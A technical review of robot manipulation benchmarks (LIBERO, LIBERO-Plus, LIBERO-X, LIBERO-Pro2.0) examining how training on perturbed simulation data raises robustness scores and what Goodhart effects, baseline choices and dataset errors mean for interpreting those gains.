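# Training on perturbed simulation data and Goodhart effects on robot robustness benchmarks

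## Robot policies, perturbation benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Robot manipulation is the branch of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as putting a bowl on a plate, opening a drawer or turning on a stove. In much current research, a single trained model, called the policy, controls the robot. It takes in camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the robot's own state (the position of its joints and gripper), and outputs the robot's next movements. Researchers compare policies mostly in simulators, because trials on real robots are expensive and hard to repeat exactly. In a recent kind of simulator test, the robustness benchmark, they move the camera, change the lighting, reword the instruction or shift the arm's starting pose, and count how often the policy still finishes the task. Most policies do much worse under at least some of these changes. Policies trained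 on the same kinds of change recover much of the lost score, but researchers disagree about what this recovery shows.

### How a policy learns and how researchers score it

Most of the policies in this dispute are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network that has already learned to relate pictures to text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, an open model that recurs throughout this literature, is trained. Its developers took a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters and trained it on more than 970,000 recorded trajectories from several kinds of robot. Users who want it to do well at particular tasks then fine-tune it on demonstrations of those tasks.

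A demonstration is a recording of one successful attempt, usually with a person steering: at every time step it holds what the cameras and joint sensors registered and what action the operator took. For the simulated benchmark that most of this work uses, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, had human experts steer the arm through every task 50 times with a 3D mouse. Fine-tuning on such recordings is imitation learning in its simplest form, behavioural cloning. The training procedure adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make this quantity small:

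$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_t \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o_{\le t}, \text{task}),\; a_t\big)\right]$$

Here $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed up to time $t$, $a_t$ is the action the human took at time $t$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the policy's proposed action is from the human's. The loss depends only on this distance, so a policy that finds the bowl in the image and one that has learned where the bowl usually stands can reach the same low loss, as long as the bowl is always in roughly the same place.

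A rollout is one attempt by a policy at a task, from the starting scene to success or a time limit. Researchers score a policy by its success rate, the percentage of rollouts that succeed. LIBERO defines each task's goal as a list of conditions that the simulator can check, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open", and a rollout succeeds when all of them hold. There is no partial credit, so an arm that drops the bowl a centimetre from the plate scores the same as an arm that never moves.

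### LIBERO, and why 95% on it says little

LIBERO has 130 tabletop tasks, but VLA researchers mostly report results on 40 of them, in four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, the robot must identify the right one of two identical bowls by its location. The Object suite changes which object the robot has to fetch, the Goal suite keeps the scene fixed and changes what the robot has to do, and the Long suite has longer tasks with several steps. Researchers usually run each task 50 times from slightly different starting scenes, for a total of 2,000 rollouts per policy.

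Scores on those 40 tasks are close to 100%. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster variant of OpenVLA fine-tuned separately on each suite, reaches 97.1%. OpenVLA-OFT_m, trained on all four suites together, reaches 97.6%. With 2,000 rollouts each, chance alone could explain the half-point gap.

The bigger problem is that the test differs so little from the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and success condition as its training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and by amounts too small to notice by eye. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *LIBERO-X* and add that the demonstrations for each task follow nearly the same motion, so a policy can do well by replaying a template. LIBERO's designers built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot learns tasks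 one after another and may forget the earlier ones, so it made sense to test the robot on tasks it had already practised. VLA researchers adopted the tasks without studying lifelong learning.

*How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) measures how well replaying demonstrations works, using a controller with no trained policy. The controller stores frames from 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations. At each step it finds the stored moments most similar to the current one, averages the movements that followed them, and carries out the result. It succeeds in 91.7% of rollouts, ahead of some published VLAs under the same protocol. With only a tenth of the demonstrations, its success rate falls to 77.4%, as one would expect if success depends on having a recorded example close to every test scene. When it ignores the instruction, it still scores 99.6% on the Object suite, where the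 picture is evidently enough to identify the task, but falls to 8.8% on the Goal suite, where all ten tasks begin from the same scene.

A high score from a lookup does not prove that VLAs work like lookups. The evidence on the VLAs themselves comes partly from Zhou and colleagues, who altered the scenes and instructions. In one task, the robot is told to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot reached for the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle normally stands. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot fetched the salad dressing much as before. These are single cases chosen as illustrations, but the same researchers also moved target objects by measured distances. OpenVLA and π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, failed every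 time once the displacement passed 0.2 simulator units. The company's later model, π0.5, reached that point at about 0.4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that scores above 90% on LIBERO largely reflect rote memorisation. That may be a little strong, since a policy that can locate objects over a narrow range would fail in the same way. The standard LIBERO test would not distinguish such a policy from one that had memorised the task.

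### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark at the centre of the dispute, keeps LIBERO's 40 tasks and changes the conditions around them. A perturbation is a controlled change to a test scene, instruction or sensor that leaves the task the same, so a robot that had to put the bowl on the plate still has to do so. Perturbations are grouped into families, such as camera viewpoint or lighting, and each particular setting within a family is a perturbation value. For example, moving the camera 30 degrees to the left is one value in the camera viewpoint family. The distinction matters because a policy can be tested on an unfamiliar value from a very familiar family.

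Fei and colleagues chose seven families to disturb every input a VLA has: images, robot state and language. They count 21 sub-types within the families, though their appendix describes only 20. The camera family, for instance, covers changes in the camera's distance, its position around the scene, and the direction it points. The table gives one example from each family, the number of test tasks in it, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on them.

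| Family | An example | Tasks | OpenVLA-OFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | The outside camera stands twice as far from the scene | 1,599 | 56.4 |
| Robot starting state | The arm begins with its joints turned away from their usual angles | 1,550 | 31.9 |
| Language | "Push the plate to the front of the stove" becomes "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove" | 1,537 | 79.5 |
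| Lighting | Red light gives every object a reddish tint | 1,142 | 88.7 |
| Background texture | A brick wall replaces a painted one | 1,076 | 93.3 |
| Sensor noise | Simulated fog washes out the camera image | 1,601 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | Extra, unfamiliar objects stand on the table | 1,525 | 74.2 |

Fei and colleagues selected the benchmark's 10,030 tasks from 14,000 automatically generated candidates, 500 for each pairing of a suite with a family. They ran a group of existing policies on all the candidates, removed those that all or nearly all of the policies solved, and balanced the sub-types. The benchmark is therefore somewhat harder than a random sample of perturbed scenes would be, in a way that depends on which policies existed in 2025.

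Users of the *LIBERO-plus* code repository run each of the 10,030 tasks once, instead of LIBERO's 50 times, and leave the rest of the evaluation nearly unchanged. One rollout shows almost nothing about performance at a particular camera position, but the errors average out over a whole family of tasks. With 1,599 camera tasks, a score of 56.4% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way, assuming the rollouts are independent.

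### What untrained policies score

Fei and colleagues first tested ten policies zero-shot, meaning that the policies had not trained on the benchmark's perturbed data. Their training methods varied. RIPT-VLA, for example, added reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, after imitation. On the 14,000 candidate tasks, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera changed and to 37.2% when the arm started from a different pose. π0 fell further, from 94.2% to 15.8% and 6.6% respectively. These figures differ a little from those in the table, which come from the final 10,030 tasks, so it matters which set a quoted LIBERO-Plus baseline refers to. New backgrounds lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by less than five points.

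The camera perturbations move only the outside camera, but OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A version of the same policy without the wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8% under the camera changes. So a good part of the 59.7% probably comes from the wrist camera, which the perturbations don't move, rather than from tolerance of new viewpoints.

The language scores are harder to take at face value. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only to 81.5% when the instructions were reworded. Fei and colleagues doubted that this showed an understanding of paraphrase, so they gave the policy a blank instruction, and its success rate on the Object suite barely changed. When they then named a different object in the same scene, asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm typically went for the original object. A policy that pays little attention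 to the instruction will be robust to rewording, so even before anyone had trained on the benchmark, a respectable robustness score reflected something other than the ability it was meant to measure.

Grachev and colleagues also ran their lookup controller on 420 of the LIBERO-Plus variants, 60 from each family. It succeeded in 82.4% of them and beat seven of the nine VLAs they tested. They argue that this is because most LIBERO-Plus perturbations don't change the motion needed to complete the task. When the wall turns to brick or fog covers the image, the motion from the demonstrations still works, and the policy only has to recognise which one to use. The exceptions are changed starting poses and moved target objects, which require the arm to travel a different path. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a policy can recognise a familiar situation when the image looks different,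 which is a useful ability in a robot but much narrower than "robustness" suggests.

### Goodhart's law and the question it raises

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it. Suppose the driving examiners in a town always use the same few routes. As long as learners don't know the routes, passing is decent evidence that they can drive on unfamiliar roads. Once the driving schools find out and rehearse every junction, the pass rate goes up. The new drivers may even be somewhat better than the old ones, since rehearsing the routes is still driving practice. But a pass is now weaker evidence of how well someone will drive in the next town, and nobody can tell from the pass rate alone how much weaker.

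The zero-shot scores on LIBERO-Plus come from policies that were not trained for its perturbations. OpenVLA-OFT's 37.2% success rate from unfamiliar starting poses is therefore useful mainly as a sample of how the policy handles changes its developers did not plan for, including many that no benchmark contains. But Fei and colleagues also released a training set of perturbed demonstrations, and other groups can generate their own. A developer can now train a policy on thousands of scenes with the camera moved and then test it on the same kind of scene.

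When a policy trains on the same families of perturbations that a benchmark tests, its score will almost certainly rise, and some of the rise may reflect the robustness the developer wanted. A policy that trained with the camera 30 degrees to the left and then succeeds at 35 degrees may have learned to locate objects from any viewpoint. It may instead have learned to interpolate between the viewpoints it trained on, or to handle the way this simulator renders them. All of these produce the same success rate on the benchmark, so the score alone can't be used to tell which one the policy learned. But we would expect them to lead to very different performance in a real kitchen, where an object might block half the camera's view.

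## Making perturbed training data in a simulator

Fei and colleagues made the LIBERO-Plus training set without new human demonstrations, by playing back the recorded movements from existing LIBERO demonstrations in altered scenes. This takes little effort and works well for many perturbations, but it can't work for those that make the recorded movement wrong.

### Replaying recorded movements

Each action in a LIBERO demonstration is seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it, and one for opening or closing it. To make a perturbed copy, a program sets up the same task with one thing changed, such as a brick wall instead of a painted one, and replays the recorded actions in order. The replay doesn't use the camera images to choose actions. The new demonstration pairs the original actions with new images that the simulator renders as the arm moves.

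Fei and colleagues then kept only the trajectories that completed the task and deleted idle actions, the time steps at which the operator did nothing. Idle steps are a problem in behavioural cloning because the picture barely changes while the arm stands still, so a policy that has learned to pause at that picture may keep pausing until time runs out.

They collected 22,400 trajectories and kept over 20,000. The table shows how the trajectories divide among the families that the benchmark tests.

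| Perturbation | Trajectories collected | Must the robot move differently? |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 4,000 | No |
| Lighting | 4,000 | No |
| Background texture | 4,000 | No |
| Sensor noise | 4,000 | No |
| Language | 4,000 | No |
| Object layout, added distractors | 2,400 | Only if one is in the way |
| Object layout, moved target | 0 | Yes |
| Robot starting state | 0 | Yes |

The 22,400 trajectories come from at most 2,000 distinct movements (50 demonstrations for each of 40 tasks), so each movement appears at least eleven times on average. Fei and colleagues chose settings that differ from those in the test, though sometimes only slightly.

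The perturbations in the first five rows don't change the physics, so the replay should still succeed. For noise and wording, a developer could just blur the stored images or swap the sentence. The success filter matters mainly for the distractors, where it probably biases the data. When a new object stands in the arm's path, the replay tends to hit it and fail, so the filter removes that scene. The remaining scenes contain mostly clutter that the robot can ignore.

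### Why one paper counts 14,347 episodes

In *Libra-VLA*, Wei, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a new VLA on this dataset and reported that the dataset has 14,347 episodes and 2,238,036 frames. That is over a quarter fewer episodes than the 20,000 that Fei and colleagues describe. The most likely reason is that Wei and colleagues counted the publicly downloadable files. *LIBERO+ (LeRobot v3.0, TsFile)*, a converted copy of the public dataset, has the same numbers of episodes and frames. *libero eda data*, a collection of material for a web viewer, also lists 14,347 training trajectories and links them to the original upload by an account called Sylvest.

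It is unclear why the upload is smaller than the set in the paper. When Sylvest first released the files in *libero_plus_lerobot*, the description page held only a licence. Either a stricter filter during conversion or a missing batch would explain the difference. Until someone settles this, a group that trains on the data should report how many episodes it loaded, since "the LIBERO-Plus training set" could mean either version.

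According to typoverflow, the stored camera images in *libero_plus_10*, a conversion of one part of the release, are mirrored left to right. The simulator outputs images upside down, and the program that wrote the dataset rotated them by 180 degrees, which made them upright but swapped left and right. The recorded actions are not mirrored, so a bowl on the robot's left appears on the right of the image while the paired action moves the arm left. A policy trained on these pairs could reach the wrong way when it gets ordinary images in the test. Flipping the images from both cameras left to right when loading them, and leaving the states and actions unchanged, fixes the problem.

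Wei and colleagues list the original LIBERO data at 10 frames per second and the LIBERO-Plus data at 20, but one of these rates is probably wrong. An average episode has about 162 frames in the original data and 156 in LIBERO-Plus, so at the listed rates the replays would last about half as long as the originals, even though they repeat the same movements. Most training code works frame by frame, so a wrong rate wouldn't affect it, but code that aligns a mixed dataset by time would play one of the two sets at the wrong speed.

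### What replay can't teach

Suppose $o$ is an observation from an original demonstration, $a$ is the action the operator took, and $g$ is a change to the scene, such as a new wall. Replay produces the pair $(g(o), a)$. Behavioural cloning on the old and new data together then pushes the policy towards

$$\pi(g(o), \text{task}) = \pi(o, \text{task}) = a$$

The policy should act the same with or without the change. This is called invariance, and developers want it for walls, fog and red light.

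If somebody moves the bowl ten centimetres, the policy needs an action that no recording contains. Replay sends the gripper to where the bowl used to be, the grasp fails, and the filter discards the attempt. If the bowl has moved only a few millimetres, the old movement may still succeed, but then the new demonstration trains the policy to ignore the displacement.

A new starting pose causes a similar problem. The recorded actions are shifts relative to the gripper's current position, so an arm that starts five centimetres too high and replays them will close its gripper five centimetres above the bowl. Fei and colleagues left pose changes out of their training set because automatically generated trajectories for them were not reliable enough. Replayed data can therefore teach a policy to ignore a change, but not to adjust its actions to it.

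Replay is legitimate when the outside camera moves, because the bowl shifts in the image but stays in the same place relative to the robot, so the old movement is still correct. A policy could learn from such data to work out positions from any angle, but it could fit the data equally well by repeating the task's usual movement, as it could with the original demonstrations.

This is Wang and colleagues' main objection to earlier LIBERO extensions, including LIBERO-Plus. They argue that these suites vary the images but reuse the original state-action trajectories, so a policy trained on the resulting data inherits LIBERO's narrow range of movements. Their description of the data is plainly correct for LIBERO-Plus.

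Wang and colleagues have weaker experimental support for their conclusion that diversity of trajectories, more than quantity, drives generalisation. They fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on the LIBERO-Plus data and tested it on LIBERO-X, where it succeeded in 0.9% of rollouts at the easiest level. The same model fine-tuned on LIBERO-X's own, much smaller training set reached 29.0%. But only the LIBERO-X training set has scenes that closely resemble the easiest test level. Familiarity with the scenes and tasks could produce most of the gap even if diversity of movement had no effect. A better comparison would hold the tasks fixed and vary only the number of distinct movements per task.

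### New demonstrations from people and models

The direct remedy is to record new movements. For LIBERO-X, operators wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the simulated arm to record 2,520 demonstrations of 600 tasks in 100 scenes. That is about four demonstrations per task, compared with 50 in LIBERO, so the variety comes from the number of tasks rather than from many solutions to each. Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded actions in the simulator to render the camera images, which does no harm when the movements are already varied.

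People can demonstrate how to handle any change they can cope with themselves, including moved targets and blocked paths. Each demonstration takes their time, whereas replay takes almost none after the first. Their habits also affect the data. Wang and colleagues discarded demonstrations with noticeable pauses or roundabout paths. This makes the examples cleaner but probably removes many in which an operator misses a grasp and recovers, leaving few that show a policy what to do after a mistake.

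*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes a larger effort that uses both human and machine demonstrators. It defines 42 types of perturbation, of which 22 are in place before the robot starts and 20 happen during the attempt. For example, the target may slide away as the gripper approaches, or an obstacle may appear on the route to the plate. Many of these changes require a new movement, so replaying LIBERO's demonstrations would not have been enough.

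They reserved two tasks from each suite for testing, which left 32 for training. After removing combinations that made no sense or couldn't be carried out, they had 1,313 perturbed training instances. They collected 30 trajectories for each, 39,390 in total. The demonstrators were π0.5, human operators, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model that worked through the coding tool Codex and presumably controlled the arm by writing programs.

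To check the scenes, the team had π0.5 attempt every training and test instance twice in each of six rounds, then watched the videos to see whether the perturbation had worked as intended and the task was still possible. This came to 19,776 rollouts and more than 82 hours of footage. Replay needs much less checking, because a successful replay proves that the task can be done in the changed scene.

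A policy used as a demonstrator can supply successful examples only where it already succeeds. On the benchmark's test tasks, π0.5 completed 21.1% of rollouts when an obstacle appeared on its route, and 16.3% when the camera moved partway through. If a developer collected demonstrations from π0.5 alone and kept only the successes, the set would probably contain too many cases where the obstacle was barely in the way. People or a different model have to demonstrate the hard cases, so it matters which demonstrator supplied which trajectories.

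There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. LIBERO-Pro2.0 fine-tuned π0.5 on 800 perturbed demonstrations mixed with 800 ordinary ones. On tasks left out of that fine-tuning, the model's success rate with obstacles in the path rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Replay could not have produced the movements needed to go around an obstacle. However, the dataset does not vary mass or friction, and when an object "falls" from the gripper, the simulator places it somewhere the robot can reach.

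### Planned demonstrations under domain randomization

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can calculate a movement instead of copying one. The program chooses where to grasp a bowl, searches for a path that avoids collisions, moves the arm along it and checks whether the task succeeded. If the bowl moves, the program calculates a new path.

Planning combines well with domain randomization, in which the simulator randomizes the appearance or physics of each training scene. A single demonstration can then have new lighting, a new table, extra clutter and a new bowl position at once. The LIBERO-Plus training set instead has a separate batch of trajectories for each kind of change. Chen, Chen and colleagues built *RoboTwin 2.0* (2025), a data generator and benchmark for two-armed robots, around strong domain randomization.

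Most of the work of planning comes at the start. A person or a language model has to write a working procedure for each task, and the planner needs data on where each object can be grasped. After that, generating another thousand demonstrations takes only computing time. Planning suits tasks such as moving a bottle to a basket, but it is harder to apply to folding cloth or pushing a plate into place, where the outcome depends on contact that the planner has to predict.

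Planned data can also be flawed because the planner has information that the policy lacks. Suppose a cereal box hides the bowl from both cameras. The planner reads the bowl's position from the simulator and reaches straight for it, so a policy that imitates the demonstration can only learn to guess where the bowl is. A person working from the camera views would have moved the arm to get a better look. The success filter won't remove this demonstration, because the planner succeeded.

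Randomization also covers only the ranges that someone chose. If the program never draws a camera position behind the robot, a million demonstrations won't include one. And if the planner fails more often in crowded scenes, discarding its failures will leave the training set with a smaller share of crowded scenes than the settings specify.

### Reinforcement learning in perturbed scenes

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations of the perturbed task. The policy attempts the task in a changed scene, the simulator checks whether it succeeded, and training makes the successful actions more likely. RLinf, a software framework for training models by reinforcement learning, has instructions for doing this with OpenVLA-OFT in *RL with LIBERO-Pro & LIBERO-Plus Benchmark*. The instructions start from checkpoints already trained for ordinary LIBERO.

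One of the algorithms it offers, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares attempts with one another. The policy makes $G$ attempts from the same situation, attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm calculates how much better than average it was:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed, the successes get $A = 0.75$ and the failures get $-0.25$. Training then shifts the policy towards what it did in the two successes. The other algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go, and limits how far the policy can change in one update.

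In principle this covers everything the simulator can produce, including moved targets and unfamiliar starting poses, because the policy finds its own movements. But early in training, all eight attempts at a scene may fail, in which case every $A_i$ is zero and the policy learns nothing from that scene. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds from about 32% of the new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus. If every scene were equally hard, only about 5% of its groups of eight would contain no success, compared with 61% for π0, which succeeds from 6.0% of the poses. Real scenes differ in difficulty, so the hardest ones would give no signal for much longer than these averages suggest.

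Most of the computation therefore goes into rollouts. A demonstration provides a correct action at every step, while a whole attempt in reinforcement learning may show only whether it succeeded. The policy may also find unintended solutions. LIBERO checks only the outcome, so an arm that knocks the bowl across the table and happens to land it on the plate gets full credit. Such a trick might work reliably in a simulator with imperfect contact physics and then fail on a real robot.

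Reinforcement learning in unperturbed scenes doesn't seem to be enough to improve robustness. RIPT-VLA, which starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds reinforcement learning, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus in zero-shot tests by Fei and colleagues, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6%. The policy probably has to train on perturbed scenes, as it does in the recipes from RLinf.

Those recipes leave it to users to separate training scenes from test scenes. Training and evaluation share the same configuration file, and one setting, `LIBERO_TYPE`, switches both to LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-PRO. The instructions describe no separate set of scenes for training, although Fei and colleagues intended their 10,030 tasks for testing only. Users who don't divide the scenes may well train a policy on the same scenes later used to score it.

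## Fine-tuning on the data and reading the gain

Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on their perturbed training set and ran it on the 10,030 test tasks. It succeeded on 79.5%, compared with 67.9% for OpenVLA-OFT_m, which had trained only on ordinary LIBERO. They concluded that the data makes a policy substantially more robust to unseen changes. Chance variation in the rollouts can't explain the 11.6-point gain, since the margin of error on the difference is about 1.2 points. But just over half of the gain comes from a single family of perturbations, and the size of the gain depends on which version of OpenVLA-OFT is used as the baseline.

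### The training run

The run started from the official OpenVLA-OFT weights and lasted 100,000 steps on eight A100 GPUs, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. Each step used 16 examples, two per GPU, and each example was one moment from a demonstration. Wei and colleagues call the resulting policy OpenVLA-OFT+.

The batch size of 16 comes from Fei and colleagues' preprint, last revised in December 2025. The supplement to the version published in June 2026 at CVPR, a computer vision conference, gives 64 examples per GPU, or 512 in total, with the same number of steps and learning rate. At 16 examples per step, training would cover about 70% of the 2.24 million frames in the public training set once. At 512, it would cover the whole set about 23 times, giving the policy far more opportunity to memorise particular images. The smaller number is probably closer to the truth, because 64 examples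 at once is a lot for a 7-billion-parameter model on one GPU, but anyone repeating the run should confirm the batch size with Fei and colleagues.

The table compares the two policies. The last column is the number of points that each family adds to the overall rise.

| Family | Tasks | OpenVLA-OFT_m (%) | OpenVLA-OFT+ (%) | Gain | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 1,599 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 | 5.9 |
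| Robot starting state | 1,550 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Language | 1,537 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Background texture | 1,076 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Sensor noise | 1,601 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| All | 10,030 | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

### Splitting the gain by family

The overall score counts every task equally, so a family adds its own gain multiplied by its share of the tasks. For the camera family, this is

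$$\frac{1{,}599}{10{,}030} \times 37.2 \approx 5.9$$

Camera tasks make up 16% of the benchmark and account for 51% of the rise in success. Language, lighting and background tasks together add about 1.3 points, although more than half of the trajectories Fei and colleagues collected were for those three families. On the 8,431 tasks where the camera is not moved, success rose from 70.3% to 77.0%.

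Lighting and background had little room to improve, since OpenVLA-OFT_m already succeeded in more than 90% of those tasks, so the share of failures removed is a fairer measure for them. Training removed 84% of the camera failures and half of the noise failures. It removed between 25% and 32% of the failures in language, lighting, background and layout, and 11% of those from new starting poses, which the training set leaves out. New starting poses now account for just over half of all remaining failures. A perfect camera score would add only 1.1 points to the total, so any much larger gain would have to come from the other categories.

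The smallest gains are the least certain. The 2.2-point gain for lighting barely exceeds its margin of error of about 2.0 points. These margins cover only random variation between rollouts. Fei and colleagues report a single fine-tuned policy, so their results don't show how much the scores would vary if the policy were retrained with a different random seed.

The supplement also breaks each family down by suite, and the language results differ sharply between suites. OpenVLA-OFT+ succeeds on at least 94.8% of tasks with reworded instructions in the Spatial, Object and Long suites, but on only 55.1% in Goal, where wording matters most because the image doesn't identify the task. Training on some 4,000 trajectories with reworded instructions raised the Goal score only from 47.6%. This weakness is hard to see in the family average of 85.8%.

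### Which baseline to subtract

Plain OpenVLA-OFT, with its separate policy for each suite, scored 69.6%. Against that baseline the gain is 9.9 points instead of 11.6.

The choice of baseline matters more for individual families. When the baseline is OpenVLA-OFT instead of OpenVLA-OFT_m, the camera gain hardly changes, at 36.4 points, but the gain for object layout shrinks from 8.9 to 3.4 points and the gain for lighting grows from 2.2 to 6.2. For new starting poses, the 8.6-point gain becomes a loss of 1.6, which is within the margin of error. The fine-tuned policy therefore handles unfamiliar poses better than OpenVLA-OFT_m, but no better than the existing OpenVLA-OFT. Within a single suite, even the camera gain can depend on the baseline. On Spatial, it is 43.1 points against OpenVLA-OFT_m and 10.1 against OpenVLA-OFT.

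OpenVLA-OFT_m is the closer match if OpenVLA-OFT+ is also a single policy for all the suites, as it appears to be. OpenVLA-OFT_m was probably the starting point too, though "official OpenVLA-OFT weights" could mean either version. Someone deciding which policy to use would care more about the comparison with OpenVLA-OFT, since that was the best existing policy on the benchmark. Reporting both comparisons takes no extra work.

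Anyone rerunning the baseline could load the wrong checkpoint, because Fei and colleagues' list of model addresses gives OpenVLA-OFT_m the name of a checkpoint fine-tuned on the Spatial suite. This is almost certainly a mistake, since OpenVLA-OFT_m scored 77.1% on the perturbed Object tasks, far more than one would expect from a policy trained only on Spatial tasks. A group that downloaded the checkpoint by that name would probably get a much weaker baseline and overstate the gain.

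The text of the preprint contains a similar slip. Fei and colleagues write that the camera score of 92.8% is 37.2 points ahead of the next best model, but that is the lead over OpenVLA-OFT_m. The next best model was π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs actions as discrete tokens. It scored 65.1%, so the lead is 27.7 points.

The baseline score also fell when Fei and colleagues selected the final tasks. OpenVLA-OFT_m's success rate on new starting poses was 30.6% among the 14,000 candidate tasks but only 21.7% in the final benchmark. Much of that drop is expected, because they removed tasks that most policies solved. But if they used the same rollouts for selection and for the final scores, they would have tended to keep tasks that the old policies failed by chance, which would lower those policies' scores but not the new one's. That could inflate the gains a little.

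### The missing control run

OpenVLA-OFT+ differs from OpenVLA-OFT_m because it trained on perturbed scenes and for another 100,000 steps. To separate the effects of these two changes, one would train the same starting weights for just as long, with the same settings, on unperturbed demonstrations. Ideally these would also be replays with the idle actions removed, so that only the perturbations differed. Neither the preprint nor the conference supplement reports such a run.

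Suppose the control policy scored 71%. Then the perturbations would account for 8.5 points of the gain, and the extra training for the other 3.1. If more training on LIBERO's narrow set of scenes made the policy more brittle, the control could instead score below 67.9%, and the perturbed data would account for more than 11.6 points.

This casts little doubt on the camera result, because further practice from one viewpoint seems unlikely to cut failures at other viewpoints by 84%. It casts more doubt on the gains of 2 to 9 points. The starting-pose score rose by 8.6 points without any training data for that family, so something other than direct practice can evidently move a score by that much.

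The published results tables also have no score for OpenVLA-OFT+ on ordinary LIBERO, so readers cannot tell whether the policy's gain came with a drop in its original performance.

### Why the camera scores recover so easily

A camera score in the 50s may come almost entirely from the wrist camera. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues replaced the outside camera's image with a black frame, and three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts. OpenVLA-OFT_m's 55.6% with a moved camera falls within that range.

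Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, tested how much of a policy has to change to fix this. They divided π0.5 into the visual encoder, which turns each image into tokens (lists of numbers describing patches of the image), and the rest of the model, which produces actions from the tokens and the instruction. They suspected that a new viewpoint distorts the tokens, while the part that chooses the actions still works.

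In their first method, they froze the whole policy and trained only a correction to the tokens:

$$\hat{F} = (1 + \gamma) \odot F + \beta$$

Here $F$ holds the original tokens, each with 2,048 numbers, and $\odot$ is element-by-element multiplication. The learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 numbers each, so the correction has about 4,000 parameters. It rescales and shifts each feature in the same way for every image.

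Their second method adjusts the visual encoder's weights using LoRA, which adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each large frozen one. For comparison, they also applied LoRA to the whole policy. In each case the policy got one human demonstration per task under the new visual conditions. Training the LoRA versions took 2,000 steps on one GPU. The table gives the success rates at new camera viewpoints.

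| What Li and colleagues trained | Trainable parameters | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 48.5 |
| A correction to the tokens | 4,000 | 87.1 |
| The visual encoder | 4.7 million | 90.8 |
| The whole policy | 467 million | 90.3 |

A correction with 4,000 numbers is too small to encode new movements for 40 tasks, so the policy must already have known the movements and been unable to use them from the new viewpoint. That would also explain why the replayed LIBERO-Plus data works so well for this family, because the policy only has to learn how the familiar scene looks from elsewhere.

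Li and colleagues also tested their encoder method on the lighting, texture and noise changes in LIBERO-Plus. The average across these three and the camera changes rose from 83.6% to 94.8%, with camera changes accounting for 94% of the rise. π0.5 already scored above 93% on the other three.

They take their results as evidence of untapped robustness in existing VLAs. That seems too generous, because the robot needs a demonstration under the new conditions before it recovers. An owner who moves the camera on purpose could record one, but the method helps much less if the camera gets knocked during a task. OpenVLA-OFT+, which had no demonstrations from these viewpoints, scored 65.2% on them.

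It is also unclear whether the repaired policies use the outside camera to locate objects again or have learned to ignore it and rely on the wrist camera. Testing them with the outside image blacked out, as Fei and colleagues did with policies that had not been trained on perturbed data, would help show which.

### The same total without the perturbed data

Wei and colleagues' policy, Libra-VLA, scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus zero-shot, the same as OpenVLA-OFT+ after 100,000 training steps on perturbed data. Libra-VLA had no large-scale pretraining on robot data. One of its modules sets a rough direction of movement, and another computes the precise motion.

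The two policies have the same total score, but OpenVLA-OFT+ scores 23.9 points higher when the camera moves, and Libra-VLA scores 18.5 points higher from new starting poses. A developer who looked only at the totals would have no reason to prefer either, even for a robot whose camera never moves.

Wei and colleagues then trained Libra-VLA on the LIBERO-Plus data as well.

| Family | Zero-shot (%) | After training on LIBERO-Plus data (%) | Change |
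|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 68.9 | 94.5 | +25.6 |
| Robot starting state | 48.8 | 41.8 | −7.0 |
| Language | 92.7 | 83.2 | −9.5 |
| Lighting | 97.9 | 95.3 | −2.6 |
| Background texture | 93.4 | 94.3 | +0.9 |
| Sensor noise | 86.3 | 93.7 | +7.4 |
| Object layout | 77.5 | 75.3 | −2.2 |
| Reported average | 79.5 | 82.3 | +2.8 |

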